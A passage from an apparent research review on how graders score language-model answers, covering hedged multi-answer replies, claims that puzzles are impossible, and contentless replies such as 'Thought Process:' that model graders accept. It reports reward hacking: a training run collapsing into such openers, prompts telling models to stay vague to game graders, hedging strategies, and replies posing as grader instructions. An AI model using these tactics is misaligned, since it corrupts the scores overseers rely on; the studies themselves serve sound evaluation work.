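Feng and colleagues built FactForm to label answers for studies of confidence, where the answering model gains nothing from a higher score. The fixed 0.25 would be riskier as a training reward, because a model could learn to list several answers whenever it was unsure. On 384 new answers with human labels, FactForm performed better overall than eight other graders. Its scores for correct answers fell short of full credit by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.198 for a language model that judged each answer correct or incorrect. However, FactForm gave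 wrong answers an average of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from that simpler grader.

### An attempt to fool model graders

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested hedged replies on model graders. They concluded that vague, multiple and long answers generally don't raise scores, though they had expected them to.

Two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond. Both are difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, but the researchers withheld the options and asked for free-text answers, after removing questions that make no sense without them. Each model first answered in three or four plain sentences. It then answered again under three manipulations:

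- In the verbose version, it wrote 10 to 15 sentences.
- In the "strategic" version, the prompt suggested embedding several answers if it was unsure, and told it to stay vague enough to game the grader.
- In the "forward" version, it saw the options, put the most correct one near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and presented both as valid.

GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B each graded every reply twice, once on a binary scale and once on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Khatore and colleagues report that the manipulated replies scored lower on average than the plain ones, except when Gemma graded replies on GPQA Diamond.

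They also counted successful attacks. On the binary scale, an attack succeeds if the grader rejects the plain answer and accepts the manipulated one. On the continuous scale, any rise in the score counts. The table gives the results of the strategic version on GPQA Diamond. Each range covers both answering models and two groups of questions, conceptual and calculation-based. The last column counts how often the average score rose across those four combinations and both scales.

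| Grader | Success, binary | Success, continuous | Average score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1 to 3.8% | 32.6 to 48.9% | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 to 6.5% | 20.7 to 34.9% | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8 to 9.4% | 17.4 to 47.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 7.6% | 13.0 to 28.3% | 4 of 8 |

The last column doesn't fit the claim that only Gemma's scores rose. The average rose in 12 of the 32 comparisons, and 8 of those involved the other graders. Most of the rises were small, and with about 100 questions in each group, only the largest (Gemma on Qwen2.5-7B's conceptual answers) would be statistically significant. Still, when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the replies and the graders used the continuous scale, the average rose in seven of eight comparisons. Scores fell most for GPT-4.1 mini's answers to calculation questions, where a vague reply tends to leave out the number.

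A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a success on the continuous scale, so the 48.9% success rate doesn't mean that half the attacks earned a pass. On the binary scale, the percentages are shares of all questions, including those where the plain answer had already passed and no attack could succeed, so the success rate on initially rejected answers must be higher. Some successes may also have nothing to do with hedging, because a model that answers a question twice will sometimes get it right only the second time. The experiment has no second set of plain answers to show how often that happens.

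Gemma illustrates another weakness of the measure. On the binary scale it gave far higher scores than the other graders, and on some groups of questions it accepted every reply. A grader that accepts everything has a success rate of 0%, because it never rejects a plain answer. A low success rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

It's also unclear how many of the replies listed several answers. Khatore and colleagues print one strategic reply, to a question about how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The plain answer is that they are one-ninth as long. The strategic reply says that they are shorter, often by a factor "related to the square of the atomic number", and gives neither a figure nor a second candidate. A grader that rejects this reply has rejected a vague answer, which is easier than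 rejecting a list that contains the reference. The forward replies come closer to such a list, but the prompt as printed doesn't identify the right option for the answering model. If the model chose wrongly, the reference might not appear in the reply.

The experiment shows that asking a model to be evasive is a poor way to raise its score with these graders. Khatore and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same prompts for every question and didn't adapt them to the grader's responses. The results are also hard to extend to other model graders, because xFinder, the extraction model that Molfese and colleagues tested, usually picked a single option from replies that argued for several. A stricter test would build each reply from the reference answer and a known wrong option, as in "It is either 72 or 80", and swap the order of the two answers in half the replies.

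### Counting the candidates

Khatore and colleagues suggest that graders could refuse to score replies with conflicting answers. For numbers, a rule-based grader could collect every candidate in the final answer and accept the reply only if all of them match the reference. It can't just look for the word "or", which also appears in replies that don't conflict. "72 clips, or 6 dozen" gives one quantity twice, so the grader must convert the candidates to a common form before it compares them. "1 or -1" is the complete answer to x² = 1. A reply can also mention a number only to reject it, as in "The shop sold 72 clips, not 80".

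Two candidates can also both be correct. For the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 12 in the Game of 24, a model might answer "(12-4-4)\*6, or 4\*(12/(6-4))". This reply would pass under SimpleQA's rule because it contains no error, but it fails under a contract that requires a single expression. The stricter contract is easier to enforce, since the grader can reject the reply without calculating anything, but it denies credit to a model that has solved the puzzle.

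## Replies that claim a problem is impossible

Some puzzles, such as 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the Game of 24, have no solution. The model has to say in words that such a puzzle is impossible, and the grader has to recognise that statement. This gives models another way to hedge, by offering an expression and also claiming that no solution exists.

### Where unsolvable problems come from

Developers include unsolvable problems to test whether a model identifies the flaw or makes up an answer. They often create these problems by altering solvable ones. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) pairs 150 school word problems with 150 versions that have defects such as an undefined variable or inconsistent conditions. ReliableMath, a larger set that several later studies use, contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions that either lack necessary information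 or contain a contradiction.

*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, takes its unsolvable questions from submissions that failed quality control because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. Other unsolvable problems get into test sets by accident. *RePro* (2026) warns that developers who rewrite benchmark problems can introduce conflicting constraints. If nobody notices, the old answer stays in the answer key, and a reply that correctly points out the conflict is marked wrong.

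The correct reply depends on what is wrong with the problem. If the conditions contradict each other, no answer exists. If information is missing, there may be many possible answers and no way to choose between them. "I can't solve this" describes the model's ability rather than the problem, so Peng and colleagues give models two tags, "unsolvable" and "Beyond my capabilities".

### What the grader has to decide

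A grader has to determine whether a reply claims impossibility and whether it offers a solution. If the reply does both, the grader must also determine which of the two it still maintains at the end. For example, "I thought this was impossible, but (12-4-4)\*6 works" withdraws the claim of impossibility, while "(12-4-4)\*6, otherwise it is impossible" withdraws neither the claim nor the solution.

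| What the reply does | 4, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an expression only | correct if the expression is valid | wrong |
| Claims impossibility only | wrong | correct |
| Withdraws a claim of impossibility and offers an expression | correct if the expression is valid | wrong |
| Withdraws an expression and claims impossibility | wrong | correct |
| Does both and withdraws neither | wrong | wrong |
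| Does neither | wrong | wrong |

The verdicts most open to dispute are those for replies that give a valid expression, also claim the puzzle is impossible, and withdraw neither. The contract for these puzzles requires a reply to commit to an answer, which these replies don't do. But a valid expression proves that the puzzle has a solution, so a person who wants one could ignore the claim of impossibility.

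A reply can also contain an expression that isn't meant as a solution. In "The most I can make is (1+1)\*(1+1) = 4, so 24 is impossible", the expression is part of a good explanation of why the problem is impossible. A parser that treats every expression as an answer would wrongly reject this reply.

### Why keyword matching fails

The simplest way to detect a claim of impossibility is to search for the word "impossible". The table shows four replies for which this search gives a wrong or doubtful result.

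| Puzzle | Reply | Keyword found? | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | It is not impossible: (12-4-4)\*6 | yes | offers a solution |
| 4, 4, 6, 12 | It is impossible to miss that (12-4-4)\*6 works | yes | offers a solution |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Impossible, unless the numbers may be reused, in which case (1+1+1+1)\*(1+1+1+1+1+1) | yes | claims impossibility on one condition |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Four ones can never make 24 | no | claims impossibility |

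The error depends on how the grader uses the keyword. If the word overrides any expression in the reply, the grader rejects both correct solutions to the first puzzle. If the grader looks for the word only when the puzzle is unsolvable, it accepts "This is not impossible, but I haven't found the expression" as a correct reply to the puzzle with four ones.

Even a person would find the reply with "unless" hard to judge. If the prompt says that each number must appear exactly once, the condition is false, and the reply amounts to a correct claim of impossibility. A stricter contract could reject the reply for also offering an expression. For 4, 4, 6 and 12, "Impossible, unless the numbers may be reused, in which case 12+12" is wrong under either contract, because the puzzle has a solution that follows the rules.

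A longer list of keywords finds more claims of impossibility but creates new errors. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) includes a reply to a question about dividing 10 by 0, which concludes that the answer is "undefined". A grader could add that word to its list, but "undefined" is also the correct answer to an ordinary question about the tangent of 90 degrees. The paper also has a prompt that asks the model to state whether the problem is "solvable" or "unsolvable", and a substring search for "solvable" matches both words.

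A fixed tag avoids most of these problems because the grader can ignore the prose and read only the final box, which must contain either an expression or the word "unsolvable". However, a prompt that explains the tag also reveals that the problem may have no solution, so the test no longer measures whether the model would detect the flaw without that hint.

### What a hedge can earn

Suppose a test set has 100 puzzles, half of them unsolvable. A model always offers an expression, and its expression is valid for 60% of the solvable puzzles. It scores 30%.

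Now the model adds "otherwise it is impossible" to every reply. The grader gives credit for a valid expression when the puzzle is solvable and for the word "impossible" when it isn't, so the score rises to 80% even though the model can't tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A model that always answers "impossible" scores 50%.

| Strategy | Solvable puzzles | Unsolvable puzzles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
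| Always offers an expression | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Always answers "impossible" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Does both, and the grader credits the keyword | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Does both, and the grader requires one position | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall score also depends on the mix of problems. Unsolvable problems make up 78% of ReliableMath, so a model that called every problem unsolvable would score 78% on the whole set.

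Developers should therefore report the scores on solvable and unsolvable problems separately, because models with similar averages can differ widely in how many problems they solve. In Peng and colleagues' results on a set of easy mazes, Qwen3-1.7B found no correct path through any solvable maze but recognised 85.6% of the unsolvable ones, for an average of 42.8%. Qwen3-4B solved 32.7% of the solvable mazes and recognised 55.6% of the unsolvable ones, for an average of 44.1%.

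Separate scores expose a model that always answers "impossible", but not one that hedges. The hedging model's scores of 60% and 100% look like those of a model that is good at recognising unsolvable puzzles. A developer can detect the hedging by also running the keyword test on the solvable puzzles and reporting how often it finds a claim of impossibility. The hedging model makes that claim in every reply to both kinds of puzzle.

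### Solvability labels from exact solvers

All these scores require the developer to know which problems are solvable. For number puzzles, a program can find out by exhaustive search. Peng and colleagues did this for UnsolvableQA, a dataset they published in December 2025. Its test set has 899 problems, including 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable Game of 24 items. Their generator draws four to six numbers between 1 and 13. With four numbers, the search covers 5 tree shapes, 24 orders and 64 choices of operations, or 7,680 expressions before the program removes duplicates. With six numbers, it covers about 31 million.

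UnsolvableQA also contains mazes, two kinds of route-finding problem on graphs and a logic puzzle called Hitori, all labeled by exact solvers. No such solver exists for its problems from the AIME, so the researchers had a language model plant a contradiction in each one. Another model then looked for the contradiction. If it found none, the researchers showed it the intended contradiction and asked again, which could lead it to agree. They also checked the final test set by hand.

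One altered AIME problem asks for Q+R and adds a condition on its remainder after division by 7. DeepSeek-V3.2-R calculated that Q+R was 699, found that 699 violates the condition, and concluded that the problem was unsolvable. A parser that took the last number before the tag could easily return a number from this working as the answer.

The table gives the share of solvable problems that each model solved and the share of unsolvable ones that it recognised.

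| Model | Game of 24, solved | Game of 24, recognised | AIME, solved | AIME, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 98.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.1, low setting | 14.0% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 17.0% | 67.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 94.5% | 99.0% | 69.6% | 40.4% |

Peng and colleagues' grader checks for a boxed "unsolvable" tag, but they don't report comparing its verdicts with human ones. GPT-5.1 scored 14% on solvable Game of 24 items, which is surprisingly low next to its 61.7% on the AIME. Without checking its replies, it's unclear whether the model failed to solve the puzzles or wrote its expressions in a form the grader couldn't parse.

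The paper doesn't specify how to score a reply that contains both an expression and the tag. If the grader uses only the last box, the score depends on which of the two comes last. If it accepts the tag anywhere, such a reply can earn credit on both solvable and impossible puzzles.

In training, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution or a correct "unsolvable" and took away 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The penalty is meant to stop a model from claiming impossibility whenever it is unsure. Suppose the model thinks a puzzle is unsolvable with probability p, and would solve it with probability ε if a solution exists. Attempting a solution has an expected reward of (1-p) × ε. Claiming impossibility has an expected reward of p + (1-p) × ρ, where ρ is the penalty, written as a negative number. An attempt is the better choice when

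p < (ε - ρ) / (1 + ε - ρ)

For the model that solves 60% of solvable puzzles, this limit is 37.5% without a penalty and about 52% with a penalty of 0.5. Suppose half the puzzles are unsolvable and the model can't tell which. Without the penalty, it scores higher by answering "unsolvable" every time, but with the penalty it scores higher by attempting every puzzle.

The penalty may not prevent hedging, because the total reward is the sum of separate parts for solutions and claims. If the program calculates these parts independently, a reply with both a valid expression and the tag earns 0.5 on a solvable puzzle and 1 on an unsolvable one. The model in the example would then average 0.55 by always including both, compared with 0.30 for expressions alone and 0.25 for the tag alone.

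Exact solvers can also label much larger sets, such as the 3,474,900 number puzzles in *4OPS* (Zeytuncu, 2026), about 87% of which are solvable. Each puzzle has five single-digit numbers, a sixth number that is 25, 50 or 75, and a three-digit target. The dataset is intended for teaching arithmetic, but a developer could use its labels to grade language models' claims that a puzzle is impossible.

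The labels are correct only under the solver's rules. In *4OPS*, a solution may leave numbers out, but every intermediate result must be a positive whole number. If the Game of 24 also banned fractions but still required all four numbers, 3, 3, 8, 8 would have no solution, because 8/(3-8/3) uses a fraction. Under the *4OPS* rules, 3\*8 would solve it, because numbers can be left out. A model that applies different rules from the solver can therefore make a claim that is true under its own rules but contradicts the label.

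A model may also use superficial features to guess whether a puzzle is solvable. Zeytuncu trained a simple statistical model to predict solvability from properties of the numbers and the target, without searching for a solution. It was right about 90% of the time, only 3 points better than always answering "solvable". It recognised most of the solvable puzzles. If it had recognised all of them, 90% accuracy would mean it found only about a quarter of the unsolvable ones.

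### Graders that read the final position

Xiros and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to identify the final conclusion of each reply to a mathematics word problem. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used the same grader and instructions for replies in English, French and Greek. They chose a model over phrase matching because the assessment in a reply to an unsolvable problem often changes along the way.

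The grader labels a reply "unsolvable" if it ends by concluding that the problem is impossible, contradictory or missing information. It labels every other reply "solved", even if the solution is wrong or incomplete. The grader is told not to judge the mathematics or decide whether the problem is really solvable. The researchers then compare the label with the dataset's record of which problems are unsolvable.

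One problem asks for the number of licence plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the contradiction, calculated 2,340, halved it without justification and answered 1,170. The model grader labelled this reply "solved", which counts as a made-up answer because the problem is unsolvable. A keyword search would also have got this case right, since the reply never mentions a problem with the question. The model grader has an advantage when a reply concludes "undefined" without using any of the listed keywords.

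Both teams compared the grader with human annotators on 100 replies. Xiros and colleagues had two annotators, and the grader agreed with each of them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.96 between the annotators. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues had one annotator, who agreed with the grader on 93 replies. The 95% interval for that agreement rate is about 86% to 97%. If the two labels were about equally common, 93% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.86.

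The two papers describe the grader's task differently. Under the instructions, graders label a reply by its final position, but Xiros and colleagues say that the annotators judged its dominant behaviour throughout. A reply that spends two pages on a calculation and then finds a contradiction is "unsolvable" by its final position but "solved" by its dominant behaviour. The high agreement suggests that few of the 100 replies were like this, or that the annotators followed the instructions in practice.

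There is no label for a reply that holds both positions. Under a literal reading of the instructions, the verdict depends on the order and the wording:

- "(1+1+1+1)\*6, otherwise it is impossible" is "solved", because the reply never concludes that the puzzle is impossible.
- "This is impossible, so I suggest (1+1+1+1)\*6" is "solved", because the reply returns to solving the puzzle.
- "(1+1+1+1)\*6. This is impossible." is "unsolvable", because the claim comes last.

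The last of these would earn credit on an unsolvable puzzle even though it still offered an expression as a solution. Neither paper reports how many of the 100 replies contained both a solution and a claim of impossibility, so the agreement figures are weak evidence of how the grader handles those replies. But both papers report how often models call solvable problems unsolvable, and that rate would be near 100% for a model that ended every reply with a claim of impossibility.

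Reporting both rates mattered in an experiment by Xiros and colleagues, who altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations as it wrote to make it more likely to recognise unsolvable problems. Without a further safeguard, the strongest alterations also made it reject 60 to 80% of the solvable problems, up from about 1%.

The main results of both studies concern the difference between what a model represents internally and what it writes. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. In English, the conclusions that Gemma-4-31B wrote for unsolvable problems agreed with the classifier 27% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 76% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the problem might be unsolvable.

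The warning also made all the models in the multilingual study claim impossibility far more often. Under the ordinary prompt, even the best models called only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems impossible. With the warning, the Gemma and Qwen models wrongly called solvable problems impossible more often in French and Greek than in English, though they detected unsolvable problems about equally well in all three languages.

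### Whether a correct claim needs a correct reason

If half the problems in a test set are impossible, a model that always claims impossibility is right half the time. A grader that checks only the claim can't distinguish a model that found the contradiction from one that guessed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, therefore also graded the explanation.

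The prompt told models to box "I don't know." if a problem was unsolvable and then give a reason in a fixed format. GPT-4o wrote a reference explanation for each unsolvable problem, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the reply's explanation had the same core idea, though it could accept one that was only partly complete. The table gives results for 284 unsolvable problems from the SUM dataset. The "prompted" rows are for a method that monitors a model's activations and tells it to stop and consider abstaining when the problem seems unsolvable.

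| Model | Abstained | Gave an accepted reason | Share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 19.4% | 92% |
| The same, prompted | 73.9% | 61.9% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 48.2% | 89% |
| The same, prompted | 78.2% | 69.0% | 88% |

The last column shows the number of accepted reasons divided by the number of abstentions, assuming that every accepted reason came with an abstention. With the method, the 7B model abstained many more times, but a smaller share of its abstentions had an accepted reason. Liu and colleagues point out that models that abstain more often also give more correct reasons, which is almost inevitable because a model has to abstain before it can explain why.

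People had verified the problems, but the paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's explanations or Qwen3-32B's verdicts, so it is unclear how many of the rejected reasons were wrong.

A hedged reply could earn credit under the detailed criteria in the paper's appendix whether or not the problem is solvable. The criteria count a reply as a correct abstention if it contains either "I don't know" or a reason in the required format, so a reply that boxes a number and then adds a reason why the problem is unsolvable qualifies. On a solvable problem, a separate grader compares the final answer with the reference, so the same kind of reply could pass if its number is right. The stricter definition in the main text requires "I don't know" and would exclude the boxed number.

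*Soohak* requires more than a bare claim that a problem is impossible, but less than a correct explanation. Its graders mark a refusal wrong if it doesn't address the question's mathematical validity, but they consider a brief explanation ideal, not required. They also reject a specific answer that treats the question as well posed. A reply that points out the flaw and then gives an answer under an extra assumption seems to avoid both grounds for rejection.

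Checking reasons makes grading less reliable because it adds another decision that can go wrong. Suppose a grader recognises 97% of correct claims, and a reason judge accepts 90% of good reasons and 10% of bad ones. If credit requires both, the grader accepts about 87% of correct claims with good reasons, down from 97%. It accepts about 10% of correct claims with bad reasons, also down from 97%. With these figures, the reason check reduces total errors only if more than a tenth of correct claims have bad reasons. The 8 to 16% of abstentions without an accepted reason in the table are close to that threshold, and some of those rejections may be the judge's mistakes.

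There can also be more than one good explanation of why a problem can't be solved. An altered ReliableMath problem describes a town with 1,000 residents and then says that "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of sweets. It gives the number who own certain other items and asks how many own all four. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues classify the problem as contradictory, since the town can't have both 900 and 1,000 residents. But if 900 of the 1,000 residents own sweets, the conditions are consistent and allow more than one answer, including 72 and 73. A model could therefore reply that information is missing, which is mathematically sound, but a judge with only the contradiction as its reference might reject that reply.

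Some problems have no short explanation of why they are impossible. A single expression proves that a number puzzle is solvable, and a grader can verify it at once, but a model may have to rule out thousands of expressions to prove that a puzzle is unsolvable. Four ones are an exception because they can make at most 4. For most unsolvable sets, "I tried every combination" may be the only reason a model can give, and the grader can't tell whether it is true. In those cases, it is more practical to require only the claim of impossibility and check it against the solver's label.

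To discourage guessing without having a judge assess the model's reasons, a developer can pair each unsolvable problem with the solvable one it came from and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always claims impossibility scores 0. A model that chooses with equal probability between claiming impossibility and attempting an answer gets both right for 15% of the pairs if 60% of its attempts at solvable problems succeed. With the same success rate, a model that hedges by claiming impossibility and also giving an answer would still get 60% from a keyword grader, so the grader must also reject replies that maintain both positions.

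## Contentless replies that language-model graders accept

A rule-based grader gives no credit to a reply in which it finds no number or formula, because it has nothing to compare with the reference answer. But a model grader returns a verdict on any text, and some accept a colon, a blank space or the word "Solution" as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Developers still use model graders because rule-based graders reject so many correct answers.

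### Correct answers that rules miss

Huang and colleagues measured this loss in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, testing three rule-based graders on replies by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa 0.93). The table shows recall, the share of correct replies that each grader accepted. The first four columns are mathematics datasets, and the last is WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

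| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Math-Verify rejected 5 to 12% of correct answers in mathematics and 53% in general science. Precision, the share of accepted replies that are correct, was at least 99% in mathematics and 98% in science. But precision also depends on how many of the replies are correct, so it can be high even when a grader accepts some wrong ones. If 90% of replies are correct, a grader that accepts 95% of the correct replies and 5% of the wrong ones has a precision of 99.4%.

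A language-model grader can accept many correct answers that a rule-based grader rejects, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. But unlike a rule-based grader, it can also accept a reply without comparing its answer with the reference. It predicts the next words from the question, the reference, the reply and its instructions, and any of these can push the prediction towards "yes".

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model grader accepted a single opening brace, "{", as the answer to a sum whose value was 0.3. In its written reasoning, the grader treated the brace as the set {0.3} and that set as equivalent to 0.3. The reply contained no number, so the grader must have taken 0.3 from the reference answer.

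### Ten replies without an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, and the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the others with similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader accepted about 90% of these replies.

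To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten replies: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish equivalents of "Solution". They paired each reply with every question in five test sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH and AIME (competition problems), and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning (more general questions). None of the replies answers a question, so every acceptance is a false acceptance.

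The table shows each grader's average false acceptance rate over the ten replies and five test sets, and its highest rate for any single reply on any single test set.

| Grader | Average | Highest | Reply and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Solution", AIME (tied) |
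| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

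Developers fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM for grading. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates apply to an earlier generation of graders.

Acceptance rates varied widely between replies and between test sets, which the averages don't show. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems but a full stop on none of them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the ten replies 0.7% of the time on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME. A developer who tried only one reply or one test set could have missed either weakness.

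These verdicts broke the instructions given to the general-purpose models, which were to answer "NO" if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. On 500 normal replies, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators almost as closely as GPT-4o did (kappa 0.88 and 0.90), presumably because normal replies nearly always contain an answer.

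### The grader's prompt and size

Zhao and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first left out the question, so the grader received only the reply and the reference. For the second, they had the grader reason step by step in five attempts and took the majority verdict. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate across the ten replies.

| Test set | Standard prompt | Question left out | Reasoning and majority vote |
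|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |

Leaving out the question nearly eliminated the grading errors in mathematics. Reasoning reduced errors on some test sets and increased them on others. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning raised the error rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

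Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model may solve the question itself and compare its own solution, instead of the reply, with the reference. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. It would explain why removing the question helps, and why Qwen2.5-72B made the most errors on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics sets. But it can't explain all the errors. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the contentless replies to AIME problems, most of which a model of that size can't solve, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the replies on NaturalReasoning without seeing the question.

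A grader sometimes needs the question to judge a reply correctly. The question can show that "45" means 45 degrees, or that the reply merely copied an expression it was supposed to factorise. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects.

Larger models did not consistently accept more or fewer contentless replies. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest, but its kappa with human annotators was only 0.10, so it was of little use as a grader. The 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models accepted many more. The acceptance rate fell at 7 and 14 billion parameters, where agreement with GPT-4o was also high, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

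### Training graders to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a grader to reject such replies. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a reply and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence incorrect. One of these sentences includes the words "we need to find the mode, median, and average of the donation amounts".

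Two graders were trained on the combined 180,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten test replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, compared with 0.8% and 5.4% for the 32-billion version. None of the ten replies appeared in the training data, so the graders hadn't memorised them.

Much of the improvement may come from the 160,000 ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained on those examples alone, already averaged 1.1%. It started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, which averaged 12.6% before that training, though with a different prompt. The added openers helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% for Multi-sub RM to 0.7%.

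The repair had little effect on normal grading. On VerifyBench, a set of replies graded by humans, the repaired 7B grader was right 94.5% of the time and Multi-sub RM 95.0%. On a harder version, the repaired grader was right 84.4% of the time and Multi-sub RM 82.5%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) assembled much larger sets of short strings for six general-purpose graders and four test sets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the grader accepted at least one string as the whole reply on more than 90% of the questions. Adding the strings to a full but wrong solution instead gave average acceptance rates of 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma graders. Fine-tuning on nine kinds of string in equal proportions cut Omni-Judge's acceptance of unfamiliar strings from 30.4% to 10.0%. With a hardened Qwen3-30B grader, none of ten training runs on MATH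 collapsed, compared with five of ten before the hardening.

### Generative and discriminative graders

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on 471 mathematics problems. They wrote 13 kinds of reply, including single symbols, a thousand random characters, instructions to the grader and bare claims that the answer was correct. Most of the graders were generative, meaning here that they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two versions of the xVerify grader were discriminative and gave the verdict directly.

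| Grader | Type | Average accepted | Highest for one kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | generative | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | generative | 22.8% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | generative, fine-tuned for grading | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | generative | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| General-Verifier | generative, fine-tuned for grading | 7.7% | 28.5% |
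| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B | discriminative | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | discriminative | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 77.9% figure is for replies that claim to explain a correct answer without giving one, such as "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" with no theorems after it.

Huang and colleagues describe all the generative graders as highly vulnerable, but the rates at which they accept contentless replies vary widely. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate isn't far above xVerify's, although it accepted 10% of the replies that imitated a system message. xVerify resists contentless replies without rejecting everything. In a separate test on replies that Math-Verify had rejected, its 3B version accepted 78% of the correct ones, and 90% of the replies it accepted were correct.

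Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A misleading reply can steer the reasoning that a generative grader writes, as the brace did, but a discriminative grader writes no reasoning. Training on a yes-or-no decision may also teach a grader to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a direct verdict isn't enough to make a grader reject contentless replies. Llama 3 70B accepted four in five of them under their standard prompt, which allowed only "YES" or "NO" with no explanation. Fine-tuning isn't enough either, because R1-Distill-Verifier accepted more of the attacks than the model it was built from. The most robust graders in the two studies, xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Zhao and colleagues' repaired versions, are fine-tuned and give a direct verdict. However, this pattern comes from a handful of models, and neither study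 varied one feature while holding the other constant.

### Training runs with each kind of grader

To see how these weaknesses affect training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics datasets and one general science dataset, using several graders. Math-Verify judged each reply first, and a model grader rechecked the ones it rejected. The table gives each run's highest score, averaged over six benchmarks for mathematics and measured on GPQA Diamond for science.

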